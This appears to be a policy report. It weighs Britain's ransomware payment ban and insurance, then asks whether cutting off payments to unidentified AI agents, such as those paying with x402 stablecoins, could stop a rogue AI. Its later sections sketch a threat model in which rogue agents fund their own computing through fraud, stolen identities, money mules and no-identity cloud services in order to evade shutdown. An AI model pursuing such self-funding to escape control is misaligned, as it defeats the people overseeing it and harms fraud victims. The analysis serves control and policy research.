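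Supporters of a ban can reply that paying for a decryption key may shorten a shutdown but seldom ends it. The Canadian insurance company took almost three weeks to run its key on every machine, and a victim also has to find out how the attackers got in and remove them. Some victims also pay before trying everything else. A director at a firm that had managed hundreds of negotiations told the RUSI researchers that victims became less likely to pay if they could delay the decision by even a few days.

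Stephen Boyer of the security firm Bitsight argued in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector* that a ban without exceptions stops organisations from making "a real risk trade off". He said some public authorities had spent far more on recovery than the ransom would have cost. But a ransom often looks cheap next to the recovery bill because gangs, as Boyer also said, carefully set it at a level victims are willing to pay.

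### What refusing and paying have cost

Four well-known attacks give some idea of the costs. The figures come from Baltimore's own estimate, early press reports about the British Library, Synnovis's accounts and the financial results of UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare.

| Victim | Ransom | Reported cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore's city government, 2019 | Refused to pay about $76,000 | About $18 million |
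| British Library, 2023 | Refused to pay a reported £600,000 | £6 million to £7 million |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Refused to pay a reported $50 million | About £33 million |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Paid $22 million | About $3.1 billion |

A huge recovery bill is weak evidence that refusing to pay a ransom was a mistake. Baltimore is the standard example of an expensive refusal, since the attack cost the city $18 million, about 240 times the ransom. But the city would have needed investigators, new equipment and better security even if it had paid. The total also includes about $8 million in lost or delayed revenue, some of which the city presumably collected later. Change Healthcare did pay, and its attack still cost about 140 times the ransom. To judge a refusal, one would have to compare the bill with payment to the bill without it, but each victim sees only one of them.

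Change Healthcare's experience is better evidence about paying to keep stolen files private, because a second group demanded money over its files after it had paid. However, the hacker who kept the data said the gang's leaders had cheated him of his share, so his motive may have been unusual. We also can't tell from this case how much longer American pharmacies and hospitals would have waited for their payments if the company had refused to pay the ransom.

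The British Library's chief executive, Rebecca Lawrence, told TechInformed that the library did not pay or engage with the attackers. Its recovery was slow partly because the attackers had destroyed servers. The library had safe copies of its digital collections but no suitable systems to restore them to, and a decryption key would not have rebuilt those systems. This supports the reply that paying a ransom often does not bring a quick recovery, although a library can close its catalogue for months without risking anyone's life.

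The hardest case for supporters of a ban is Synnovis, a London pathology service whose shutdown after a ransomware attack disrupted two hospital trusts. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, had contributed to a patient's death. The reported demand exceeded Synnovis's estimated losses, so refusing to pay may have been cheaper for the company, but patients bore much of the harm.

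But Synnovis was free to pay and chose not to, so its case shows the harm that can follow a refusal rather than the harm of a ban. We also do not know whether a decryption key would have restored blood testing soon enough to help that patient.

Refusing to pay can also harm other people when a gang threatens only to publish data. Seymour reports in *Australia's Ransomware Reporting Laws to Clarify True Costs and Impact* that criminals published Australians' medical histories after the health insurer Medibank refused to pay in 2022. Paying might have kept the histories private, but Medibank would have had no way to check whether it had.

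### Punishing the victim

Mark Jones, a partner at the law firm Payne Hicks Beach, told TechInformed that a ban "risks criminalising the victims". The financial trade bodies called this "double victimisation". The objection has some force, because a manager who paid to reopen a hospital could face prosecution in Britain while the attackers lived safely abroad. A fine on the hospital would come out of its budget for patients.

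The main reply is that paying a ransom harms other people, and the law often limits what people may do to others to save themselves. Britain already applies this principle to one kind of ransom. The Terrorism Act 2000 forbids payments linked to terrorist demands, according to Insurance Business' *Proposed ransom ban raises underwriting pressure on cyber insurers*. But a jury may still see a business that pays a gang to save its employees' jobs as a victim, and prosecutors might hesitate to charge it.

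Several respondents to the Home Office consultation suggested softer penalties. One wanted regulators to decide whether to punish a payer at all. Another would have reserved criminal penalties for wilful breaches of the ban. These changes would make the law fairer to victims but easier to ignore, especially for a desperate company that expected sympathy.

A government could punish intermediaries instead of victims, but banks strongly oppose this. The trade bodies argued that a bank should not be liable for processing a ransom payment, even if it has reason to suspect one, partly because customers often hide what the payment is for. But if neither the victim nor the bank is liable, a ban depends mostly on victims choosing to obey it.

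### Secret payments and a second threat

A ban could also lead victims to pay in secret. Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive told TechInformed that a victim who could recover quickly only by paying might be tempted to pay without reporting it. One organisation told the Home Office that penalties could push incidents "underground" and make the threat harder to see.

The evidence for this is thin. The trade bodies cited "international precedents" without naming any. Jones said that Italian law forbids payment, and mentioned a survey there in which 43% of companies admitted to paying. If he is right about the law, many companies there ignore it. But without knowing how many would have paid if there were no law, we can't judge from the survey whether the ban worked.

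Gangs could also blackmail companies that pay them secretly. Suppose a company breaks a ban by paying $400,000 and would face a $1 million fine if the authorities found out. The gang has the chat logs and the payment record, so it can demand more money to keep quiet. The company might rationally pay almost $1 million to avoid the fine, and a heavier penalty would let the gang demand even more.

However, a victim who foresees the second demand has another reason to refuse the first. Gangs that exposed victims who had paid would also discourage future victims from paying, though LockBit's failure to delete stolen data suggests that gangs do not always protect their reputations. A government could weaken the threat of exposure by promising leniency to payers who confess, much as the US Treasury does for sanctions violations. But if it were too lenient, companies could pay and then confess with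 little penalty.

The risk that victims will hide payments probably varies a good deal between them. A council would have to hide a ransom from its auditors and finance staff, and Boyer told ITPro that Britain's public sector "hasn't really been paying" anyway. A privately owned infrastructure company might have more ways to hide one. Some respondents to the Home Office worried that companies would pay through entities outside Britain. The trade bodies say intermediaries regularly advise victims not to tell their banks about an attack, even where payment is legal.

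### Small organisations and weak defences

The trade bodies also warned that a ban could hit small and medium-sized firms hardest because their security is often weaker. Britain's plan leaves most of these firms free to pay, so the main danger for them is that attackers may target them instead of organisations covered by the ban. Verona Johnstone-Hulse of the security company NCC Group said at a RUSI event in 2025 that a successful ban could push attacks towards manufacturers and smaller businesses, according to TechInformed.

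Extending the ban to small suppliers of hospitals and schools would close a loophole, but a firm with a handful of staff could fail if it were forbidden to pay a ransom. Adam Blake, who runs the security firm ThreatSpike, told TechInformed that the policy would not be fully effective unless it covered the outside companies that run IT for schools and hospitals.

Some organisations that would certainly be covered are poorly protected. State schools, for example, seldom have their own security teams. They may also struggle to buy insurance, which often gives victims access to recovery specialists. Nurse (2023) listed education, healthcare and the public sector among the fields where good cover could be significantly harder to get. One interviewee called insurance "quite a crutch" for county councils and police authorities and said losing it had been a challenge.

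This leads to the objection that a ban would come too early. The technology trade association techUK opposed the public-sector ban in its consultation response, according to UKAuthority's *techUK opposes ban on public sector ransomware payments*. After the government decided to go ahead, techUK's *Government presses on with plans to address ransomware threat* said that the proposals still ignored important nuances and could have unintended consequences. The financial trade bodies wanted the government to put prevention first and perhaps begin with voluntary reporting.

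Supporters of a ban can answer that organisations may never be ready if they can always pay the ransom instead. A ban with a fixed starting date would give them a deadline for testing their backups. This is a good reply to a water company that can raise money for new systems, but a poor one to a school that cannot. For schools, the case for an early ban depends on whether the government pays for the improvements.

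### How insurance pays for a ransom

A cyber insurance policy typically covers outside experts' fees, income lost while systems are down, claims by other people affected by the attack, and any ransom. MacColl and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 35 policies, all of which offered some cover for extortion or ransomware. Insurers have since raised prices, demanded better security and limited how much they will pay after ransomware attacks.

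Suppose ransomware shuts down an insured British manufacturer. The company calls a hotline, often run by a law firm, which recommends investigators and negotiators from a panel the insurer has already approved. The experts look for usable backups or a free decryption tool and check the gang against sanctions lists. If the company still wants to pay, many policies require the insurer's written consent. Others only require that the payment be necessary, reasonable and legal.

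In the Canadian case, the insurer paid the ransom itself, but today the victim usually pays and then claims the money back. If the manufacturer pays £300,000 and its policy limits ransom cover to £200,000, it bears at least £100,000 of the ransom. The insurer may also compensate it for lost sales, which the manufacturer can claim for even if it pays no ransom.

### Whether insurance encourages ransoms

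Critics argue that insurance makes victims more willing to pay because the money comes from someone else. They also say insurers prefer a ransom to a long, expensive shutdown, and that gangs seek out insured companies. In 2021, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said ransom payouts were "close to getting out of control" and called for a law against insuring them, according to ITPro's *Insurers defend ransomware payouts*. The Association of British Insurers replied that many companies could face ruin without the cover and that insurers expected them to take reasonable precautions.

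In a year of interviews and workshops with insurers, brokers, lawyers, incident responders and officials, MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms than uninsured ones. Almost everyone they interviewed said that insurers did not tell victims whether to pay. In 2019, a spokesperson for Lake City, Florida, had said that the city's insurer made the decision to pay, but someone directly involved told the researchers that the advice came from a lawyer.

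The researchers also found that insurance could help a victim refuse. A company that will be compensated for lost income can afford to wait, and the insurer's panel gives smaller firms access to specialists they might not find on their own. Insurers claimed they approved ransoms only as a last resort, but few policies defined the term. One American broker had never seen an insurer reject a victim's decision to pay, though the researchers found that insurers generally refused when they suspected a sanctions breach.

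There was better evidence that insurance could raise the ransom. In a leaked training manual, the Conti gang told its members to search victims' files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that the theft of a victim's policy severely limited the negotiator's options, since the gang could see how much the insurer would pay. This may matter most for small firms, whose policy limits are often much higher than their cash reserves.

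But the researchers doubted that gangs often choose victims because they are insured. Access brokers advertising networks for sale usually list the victim's country, revenue and industry, and the researchers found only one advertisement that mentioned insurance.

These findings do not clear the insurers, because many of the interviewees worked in the insurance industry or earned fees from its customers, and the researchers had no reliable comparison of how often similar insured and uninsured victims paid. Nurse, who worked on the RUSI study, quoted an interviewee as saying that "no-one from the insurance industry" wanted to admit on the record that insurance had amplified ransomware.

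The effect of insurance on whether victims pay may also vary between attacks. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) found that opinion was split on whether insured victims were more likely to pay. Its model could explain both views once it included how badly the attack disrupted the business and whether the gang had stolen sensitive data.

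Insurance can give a company a reason to pay a ransom or a reason to refuse. Suppose paying a £400,000 ransom would save a company £300,000 in lost sales. Without insurance, it should refuse, but if a policy covers the ransom and not the lost sales, it should pay. If paying would instead save £600,000, the company should pay without insurance, but refuse if a policy covers the lost sales and not the ransom.

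Some researchers want to ban insurers from reimbursing ransoms. MacColl and colleagues thought a ban would have little effect on most victims because few are insured. They cited a 2023 government survey which found that only 30% of British businesses had any cyber cover and 7% had a dedicated policy. But large firms are more likely to be insured and tend to pay bigger ransoms, so insurers may fund a larger share of ransom money than these figures suggest.

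The RUSI researchers preferred to make insurers enforce stricter conditions. Before an insurer approved a ransom, the victim would have to check for sanctions, notify law enforcement and show in writing that it had no other option. Similarly, France already requires victims to report an attack within 72 hours if they want to claim on their cyber policies.

### Insurers' own positions

Insurers want different things from government. A ban would save them money on ransoms, but they might pay more for long shutdowns. One broker told the RUSI researchers that a client's refusal to pay could often cost the insurer much more. An insurer that covers mainly stolen data may therefore lose less from a ban than one that covers factories.

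The Home Office summarised the written submissions to its consultation together, so it is hard to separate the insurers' views from the banks'. Respondents favoured civil over criminal penalties and asked the government to consider exemptions for victims that had exhausted every other option. They also asked for a clearer account of how the new rules would affect firms that help victims pay. The Investment Association and its co-signatories, who represent parts of the financial industry other than insurance, warned that a ban could "paralyse" insurers.

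In 2024, the Association of British Insurers, the British Insurance Brokers' Association and the International Underwriting Association issued guidance with the government's National Cyber Security Centre on how victims should respond to ransom demands, Computer Weekly reported. The guidance leaves the decision whether to pay to the victim, so the associations could support it without agreeing to a ban.

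*What the UK's ransomware payment ban means for the insurance industry* (2025), by the insurer CFC, said the British plans raised urgent questions about how businesses should manage cyber risk. Insurance Business pointed out that the plans could also affect kidnap and ransom insurance, a separate product sold in the London market.

Seymour, who works for the cyber insurer Coalition, welcomed Australia's reporting duty because existing estimates of payment rates differ widely. In one survey, 84% of Australian victims said they had paid, compared with 44% in Coveware's cases. Insurers also have a commercial reason to want better data, since it would help them set prices. But Seymour thought the 72-hour deadline might distract victims from recovery, and wanted Australia to keep adjusting the turnover threshold so the duty stayed focused on the largest businesses.

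### The emergency exemption

An emergency exemption would answer the last-resort objection. One respondent to the Home Office suggested allowing payment only when nothing else could prevent a catastrophe, and only with high-level approval. The financial trade bodies wanted flexibility if an attack could seriously harm consumers, threaten a firm's soundness or endanger financial stability.

But attackers can create these emergencies. In the earlier example, the ransom is $400,000 and an attack costs $20,000. Suppose a hospital obeys the ban, but officials let it pay in 30% of attacks that stop emergency care and in none that only lock its payroll system.

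| Rule | Expected profit from locking payroll | Expected profit from stopping emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, and 25% of hospitals pay in either case | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Ban with the exemption | −$20,000 | $100,000 |
| Ban without exemptions | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |

The exemption gives a gang a strong reason to stop emergency care. Granting it much less often would not solve the problem, because with the table's numbers a gang breaks even when officials approve just one payment in 20. The table is a simplification, since hospitals are probably more willing to pay when patients are in danger, even without a ban, and some criminals may avoid such attacks because they fear the police response.

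Refusing every exemption removes this incentive only if gangs believe the government will hold firm. An attack like the one on Synnovis could hit a hospital covered by the ban, and doctors might say that a decryption key would let them resume operations days earlier. To hold firm, the minister would then have to let identifiable patients suffer to protect unknown future ones. Gangs know how hard that would be, and they may reasonably expect the minister to give in, even if Parliament has to pass an exemption in a hurry.

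Keeping exemptions secret would not help for long, since a gang that received a payment could tell others. A government could instead base the exemption on something attackers do not control, such as whether the hospital had tested its backups before the attack. That would reward preparation and give gangs less reason to cause extra harm. But it would deny help to patients at badly run hospitals, who had no say in how those hospitals managed their computers.

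The government could also reduce the need for exemptions by preparing to help victims without paying the gang. It could keep recovery teams on call, arrange for other laboratories to take over urgent blood tests and fund replacement equipment. Refusing to pay would then do less harm, which would make a refusal more believable. Such help would have been useful in the Synnovis attack whether or not the law allowed a ransom, though it might still have been too slow for a patient who needed treatment that day.

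## What makes an AI agent unidentified

A company that sells data online may not know whether a customer is a person, a simple script or an AI agent, or who would be responsible for the agent if something went wrong. How much it can find out depends largely on how the customer pays.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes two broad kinds of payment that agents make. Some are ordinary purchases at consumer prices, which work well on cards. Others are frequent payments between programs, usually well under a dollar, for things like a database query. Cards suit these badly because of their fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment firm Stripe's standard American online rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller charging 3 cents would owe ten times the price in fees. Many agents therefore make small payments in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of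 a currency, usually the US dollar.

### Paying with a card

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to buy running shoes for less than $120. Visa, Mastercard and Google all announced schemes for such purchases in 2025. The schemes differ and a shop may use only one of them, but together they allow a purchase like this:

1. The shopper adds a card to the assistant, and the bank that issued the card checks that the shopper is the cardholder.
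2. The card network gives the assistant a token, a substitute card number that only this assistant can use. Mastercard calls it an agentic token.
3. The assistant visits the shop's website. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, it signs its requests with a cryptographic key, which the shop can look up in a directory of approved agents.
4. The shopper approves the purchase. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the shopper signs a "mandate", either for the exact basket or in advance for any purchase that meets certain conditions.
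5. The shop submits the token. The card network matches it to the real card and asks the bank to approve the charge.

The shop learns that an approved assistant placed the order, that a bank accepts the charge, and where to send the shoes. It may never see the real card number. The bank had to check the shopper's legal identity before opening the account, and a court can order the bank to disclose it. Prepaid gift cards are an exception because the issuer may not know who holds one.

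### Paying from a self-custodied wallet

The most widely used way for software to pay in stablecoins is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code reserved in 1997 and almost unused for decades, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

Suppose an agent wants a company's latest accounts from a data seller that charges 3 cents. The agent has some USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in a self-custodied wallet. This is a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its key, with no bank or exchange in between. Polygon, a blockchain network, describes the exchange in its documentation:

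1. The agent requests the file.
2. The seller's server replies with the 402 code and its payment terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to move 3 cents out of its wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server sends the signature to a facilitator, an intermediary that checks it and submits the payment to the blockchain.
5. The server delivers the file with a receipt.

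The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, the web infrastructure company that helped develop x402. The facilitator usually pays the blockchain's transaction fee.

The seller learns very little about the payer. A sample receipt in lgcarrier's *Header Contract*, one developer's version of the x402 protocol, includes the payer's wallet address, the amount and a transaction reference, but no name. Circle, which issues USDC, says the buyer could be an app with a human user, an AI agent or any other program. Neither the seller's bank nor the blockchain can reverse the payment, so a seller that wants to give a refund has to send a new payment. This makes x402 "closer to cash" than to cards, according to CryptoSlate.

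Some x402 buyers have an intermediary that may know who they are. Coinbase lets buyers pay from a wallet it provides or from one they control themselves. But the seller sees an address either way, and the protocol does not require Coinbase to vouch for its customers.

Buyers can't easily tell who receives their money. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Coinbase's catalogue of services that accept x402. It found 25,163 listings that took payment on the Base blockchain, which shared only 811 payment addresses. A rule against paying unidentified agents would require buyers to find out who was behind those addresses.

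### Four things a seller might want to know

People who talk about identifying an agent may mean any of four things:

1. The payer is software and not a person.
2. The payer is a particular piece of software, such as version 3 of a certain company's shopping assistant.
3. The payer acts for a particular principal, who answers for it.
4. The principal approved this particular payment.

A seller can know one of these without knowing the others. Online shops often know their customers' names but can't tell whether software placed the order. *The Agent Advantage*, an October 2026 survey by PYMNTS, found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently trace AI-driven visits to a purchase.

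A seller can also have proof of approval without knowing who gave it. The wallet company MetaMask lets a wallet's owner sign a delegation that limits payments to certain amounts, periods and facilitators. The signature shows that whoever controls the wallet agreed to those limits, but it doesn't show who that is.

General permission to spend is also weaker than approval of each payment. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents wallets and tested them with dishonest sellers. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent did so in 52 of 108 encounters. The agents had authority to spend, but their clients would hardly have approved of paying twice.

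For a payment cut-off, the principal matters most. Knowing that a payer is software does not distinguish a rogue AI from a weather app, and knowing which model it runs on doesn't give the authorities anyone to question or fine, since thousands of people may use the same model. Approval matters a great deal in refund disputes but means little if nobody knows who gave it. An agent without an established principal therefore counts as unidentified, even if its counterparty knows exactly which software it is dealing with.

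The counterparty should only have to verify that a trustworthy intermediary knows who the principal is and would disclose the name if the law required it. The shoe shop can rely on the shopper's bank to know this, much as the English insurer could rely on Bitfinex to know who held the ransom money. If the definition required the counterparty to learn the name itself, it would make ordinary card payments suspect and force customers to give personal details to every shop.

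Under this definition, the same agent can be identified to one seller and unidentified to another. If an agent buys shoes with its owner's card and then buys data with an anonymous wallet, it acts for the same principal both times, but only the shoe shop can establish who that principal is.

### Agent IDs and know-your-agent checks

Several researchers have proposed ways for agents to identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft of the same model has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctioned.

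*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent IDs from two other tools. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or organisation with a legal identity. Certification gives others a reason to believe claims about how the agent behaves or what it can do. An ID can carry both kinds of information, but someone has to check it first.

Payment firms have developed a related idea called "know your agent", named after banks' "know your customer" checks. The firm checks which agent is paying, for whom and within what limits. It can then issue a credential that sellers verify before accepting a payment. The credential's reliability depends on how carefully the firm checked and whether anything has changed since.

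| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A request signed with an approved agent's key | Someone with access to that key sent the request | Who the user is, and whether the software has changed |
| An agent ID | Which instance the issuer assigned the ID to | Who the principal is, unless the issuer recorded and checked it |
| Identity binding | A particular person or organisation has a link to the agent | Whether they approved this payment |
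| A know-your-agent credential | A payment firm checked the agent and its principal on a certain date | Whether someone has since stolen or sold the credential |
| A signed mandate or delegation | Whoever holds the signing key approved a purchase or a range of purchases | Who that is, unless an intermediary knows |

Only identity binding and know-your-agent checks directly address whether an agent is unidentified. Software can copy the key behind any digital credential, so the seller can verify that the payer has the right key, but not that the agent using it is the one the issuer checked.

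A public registry offers weaker evidence if nobody checks the entries. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, lets anyone declare that they own an agent's address. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, points out that these declarations are unverified and that most participants do not make them.

Even an accurate registry entry may not show where an agent's money goes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes agents that sell their work through a shared escrow contract, a program that holds the customer's money and releases it later. The contract usually pays an address other than the wallet listed in the agent's entry.

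Investigators can sometimes find out more after a payment by tracing where a wallet's money came from. Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds. Just three of these groups accounted for more than half of all x402 payments on Base, while it took the 112 busiest individual wallets to do the same. But they warn that wallets with the same source may belong to unrelated customers of one platform. Tracing also comes too late for a seller that has to decide within a second whether to accept a payment of 3 cents.

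### Six hard cases

Under this definition, an assistant that shops through its user's own login is clearly identified, so a payment cut-off would not affect it. The shop sees the user's account and card, so it can establish who the principal is even if it never notices that software placed the order.

A company's purchasing agent with its own wallet is often unidentified to sellers, even though the company would willingly take responsibility for it. In August 2026, the corporate card firm Ramp extended x402 wallets to its more than 70,000 business customers so that their agents could spend from company budgets, according to Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402 as AI agents settle $3.3M USDC*. Ramp presumably knows who these customers are and could vouch for them, but a seller that sees only a wallet address can't establish that a company is behind it. A cut-off would therefore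 apply to many harmless agents like this until their owners arranged some form of proof.

Suppose a hobbyist puts $500 in an agent's wallet, lets it sell translations to cover its costs and then forgets about it. If the agent has a valid credential in the hobbyist's name, it still counts as identified, although nobody is supervising it. The law might hold the hobbyist responsible for what the agent does, but a fine would not stop it if the hobbyist had lost the key. Credentials that expired unless the principal renewed them would reduce this problem.

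Few active wallets seem to be abandoned. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis found around 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days. Chainalysis inferred that developers were funding continuing work. But deposits can also be an agent's own earnings, and some developers design agents to cover their own costs.

An agent with a stolen identity is the most worrying case because it can pass every check. The seller believes it has identified the agent's principal, but that person knows nothing about the agent. If the definition depended on whether that person really was the principal, an honest seller could break the rule without any way of knowing, as American ransom payers can under sanctions law. A rule that honest sellers can obey has to depend on what they could reasonably verify, but an agent with a convincing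 stolen identity would then count as identified, and a rogue AI could use one to keep spending.

An agent could also hire a person to collect its money. Criminals already use "money mules", people who receive stolen funds in their own bank accounts and pass them on. A customer who paid an agent's mule would see a real name and a real account. The mule is not the agent's principal, because they don't direct the agent or know much about it, and they may think they work for an ordinary company. But unlike a victim of identity theft, the mule has agreed to take part, so a government could make them legally responsible for the agent whose money they handle, which would at least give investigators someone to question.

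A workable rule for x402 would probably have to cover every payer that could not show who was responsible for it, including people who use no AI. For example, a person might write a ten-line script that pays 1 cent for a weather forecast every morning. The script follows fixed instructions, so it is not an AI agent, and a rule about unidentified agents should ideally not cover it. But its payment looks the same as an agent's, and the seller has no reliable way to tell them apart, so agents could pass as scripts if the rule exempted scripts.

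These cases show that whether an agent is unidentified is a separate question from whether it is rogue. The purchasing agent is unidentified to the seller but fully under control, while a rogue AI with a stolen identity would count as identified. The number of harmless payers a cut-off would block depends on who uses these payment systems now.

### How much agents pay

Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of roughly 26 cents. Most were smaller, because a few large payments raise the average. In Chainalysis's data, more than 87% were below 10 cents. Almost all the money (99.6%) moved in USDC.

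Hodge judged that most of this did not come from AI agents. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. He then applied two tests to the payers that remained:

- **Permissive test:** the payer's payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million.
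- **Strict test:** the payer also kept this up for months, and either appeared in an ERC-8004 registry or paid more than one seller. These payers accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000.

The tests are based on the idea that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying the same price for the same thing. Hodge acknowledges that this could miss single-purpose agents. An agent that bought a thousand searches at 1 cent each would fail even the permissive test, while a script whose bill varied with use could pass it. An agent that bought from a new seller with only nine customers would not be tested at all. The true share could therefore lie outside the range, though the estimate would have to be far off for agents to be responsible for most of the $52.7 million.

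Chainalysis published a lower count of payments in October 2026 but attributed far more of them to agents. It counted about 138.5 million, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). The academic count by Ling and colleagues covers a shorter period.

| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
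| Chainalysis, headline figure | Base | To September 2026 | 138.5 million | |
| Chainalysis, wider figure | Base, Solana and others | To September 2026 | More than 165 million | More than $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |

The TRM Labs and Chainalysis figures differ partly because Chainalysis's headline figure covers only Base. Its wider figure, which adds Solana and other blockchains, closes a little under half of the gap. The rest may come from how each firm identifies x402 payments. The blockchain does not label them, so analysts look for transfers submitted by known facilitators, and their lists of facilitators can differ. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, instead counted every payment of the same technical form. Its total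 was $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone, but almost nine-tenths of that went through a single contract for moving funds between blockchains.

More importantly, the firms interpreted the payments differently. Chainalysis studied x402 because developers built it for commerce between agents, and treated the payments as evidence of agents' spending. Hodge started from the fact that anyone with a script can use x402. His approach is more convincing because the protocol's original purpose is weak evidence of who uses it now.

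Ling and colleagues also give good reason to distrust the raw counts. They checked whether money left the group of wallets it started in. On Base, 21% of payments were provably circular, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Facilitators cover the transaction fees, so inflating the figures costs the payer almost nothing. The researchers estimate that between about $188,000 and $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could be independent spending. They did not try to separate agents from scripts, so their results can't confirm Hodge's figures, but they do support his decision to discard much of the total.

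Agents have spent very little through x402 by either of Hodge's tests. Even his higher estimate, $1.9 million since May 2025, is about the size of one average ransom among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026. These counts exclude what agents spend through cards and company accounts, where their principals are usually easier to identify.

Nobody appears to have counted unidentified agents. Hodge sorted payers by how they behaved, and Ling and colleagues sorted them by where the payers' money went. But a seller may know who owns a wallet that looks anonymous on the blockchain. To estimate how many agents a cut-off would affect, a government would have to ask sellers and facilitators what they know about their customers.

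## Whether losing payments would stop a rogue AI

A ransomware gang that stops making money can find other work, but a rogue AI may not have that choice, because it runs on computers that somebody has to pay for. If the AI has to pay for them itself, cutting off its income could shut it down even if nothing could persuade it to stop.

### Deterrence and resource denial

A ban on ransom payments works only if gangs hear about it, believe it and decide that ransomware is no longer profitable. Cutting off payments to a rogue AI does not depend on deterring it, because a hosting company switches off a customer that does not pay, whether or not the customer wanted a profit or knew about the law.

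| | Ransom payment ban | Payment cut-off against rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Role of money | The gang's reason for attacking | The AI's means of staying in operation |
| Why the harm stops | The gang expects too little profit | The AI cannot pay for computing |
| Whether the target must know the rule | Yes | No |
| How the rule fails | Too many victims still pay, or gangs find other victims | The AI still gets enough money, or gets computing without paying |

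The cut-off instead depends on three premises that the case for a ransom ban does not need:

1. The AI needs money to keep running.
2. That money passes through points that governments can close.
3. The AI has no good substitute for the payments it loses.

Deterrence still matters where people launch such systems for profit. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that could cover their own costs without human involvement. It describes one arrangement in which each copy keeps enough money to run and sends part of any surplus to its developer. If a payment cut-off reduced this income, the developer might stop launching copies. A cut-off would have less effect on someone who released an agent as an experiment or for ideological reasons.

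Cutting off an AI's payments could also push it towards crime. An agent that needs $20 a day and can no longer sell translations has more reason to steal the money. Qu and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise revenue may drift into illegal work even without a cut-off if it pays better.

### Denton's case for controlling payments

Denton argued in September 2025 that governments could use the payment system to control AI models already in use. Governments can use the advanced chips needed for training to control AI, because a few companies make them and officials can count them and keep them from particular buyers, but this does little about a model that already exists. Denton argues that the payment system is similarly concentrated and visible, and that a government could restore a model's access to payments if its fears proved exaggerated.

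Denton expects enforcement to be imperfect but to create enough friction to discourage or limit unwanted activity. The post gives a staff member's view, not the Bank of England's, and argues mainly by analogy with money laundering controls and sanctions.

The case that losing payments would stop a rogue AI is weakest for cryptocurrency. Denton expects even decentralised networks to concentrate around a few exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Agent payments fit this so far, since almost all the money in x402 moves in Circle's USDC. But an agent that earns USDC and spends it on servers never has to convert it into ordinary money. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes a service called Conway Cloud that offers servers and AI models for stablecoins, with no account or identity check, though Bankless could not confirm that it works at any real scale.

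The company selling the computing still has to buy hardware and electricity, probably with ordinary money, so a government could pressure the seller instead of the exchange. But it would have to find every such seller, including those abroad.

Qu and colleagues think that control by governments and cloud companies would make self-funding agents rarer but not eliminate them. That would be enough for most financial crime, where stopping 95% would be a major success, but it may not be enough for an AI that can copy itself, because a few surviving copies could replace the rest.

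Fraud is another problem for Denton's argument. In 2024, the AI evaluation organisation METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents could make money through business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. This fraud caused $2.9 billion in losses in 2023, according to *Small models, big threats* (2026). A 5% share would give rogue agents about $145 million a year, enough to run almost 20,000 copies at $20 a day each.

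Much of this money already moves through banks that could see and block it. They often don't, because the victim believes the payment is genuine and approves it. Control over the payment system helps only if someone can recognise which payments to stop.

### What a copy has to earn

A simple sum shows how much income a cut-off would have to block. Suppose that one copy of a rogue AI earns e dollars a day and spends c dollars a day on computing. The cut-off blocks a share b of its income, and laundering what remains costs a share f. The copy can keep running if

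e × (1 − b) × (1 − f) ≥ c

Suppose the copy earns $100 a day, loses 30% of it to laundering and needs $20 for computing. Without a cut-off, it has $70 a day after laundering, so a cut-off would have to block more than about 71% of its income before it couldn't pay for computing. If the copy earns only $25 a day, it has $17.50 after laundering and can't pay for computing even without a cut-off.

| Daily earnings | Daily computing cost | Share of income the cut-off must block |
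|---|---|---|
| $25 | $20 | None, because the copy already fails |
| $100 | $20 | More than 71% |
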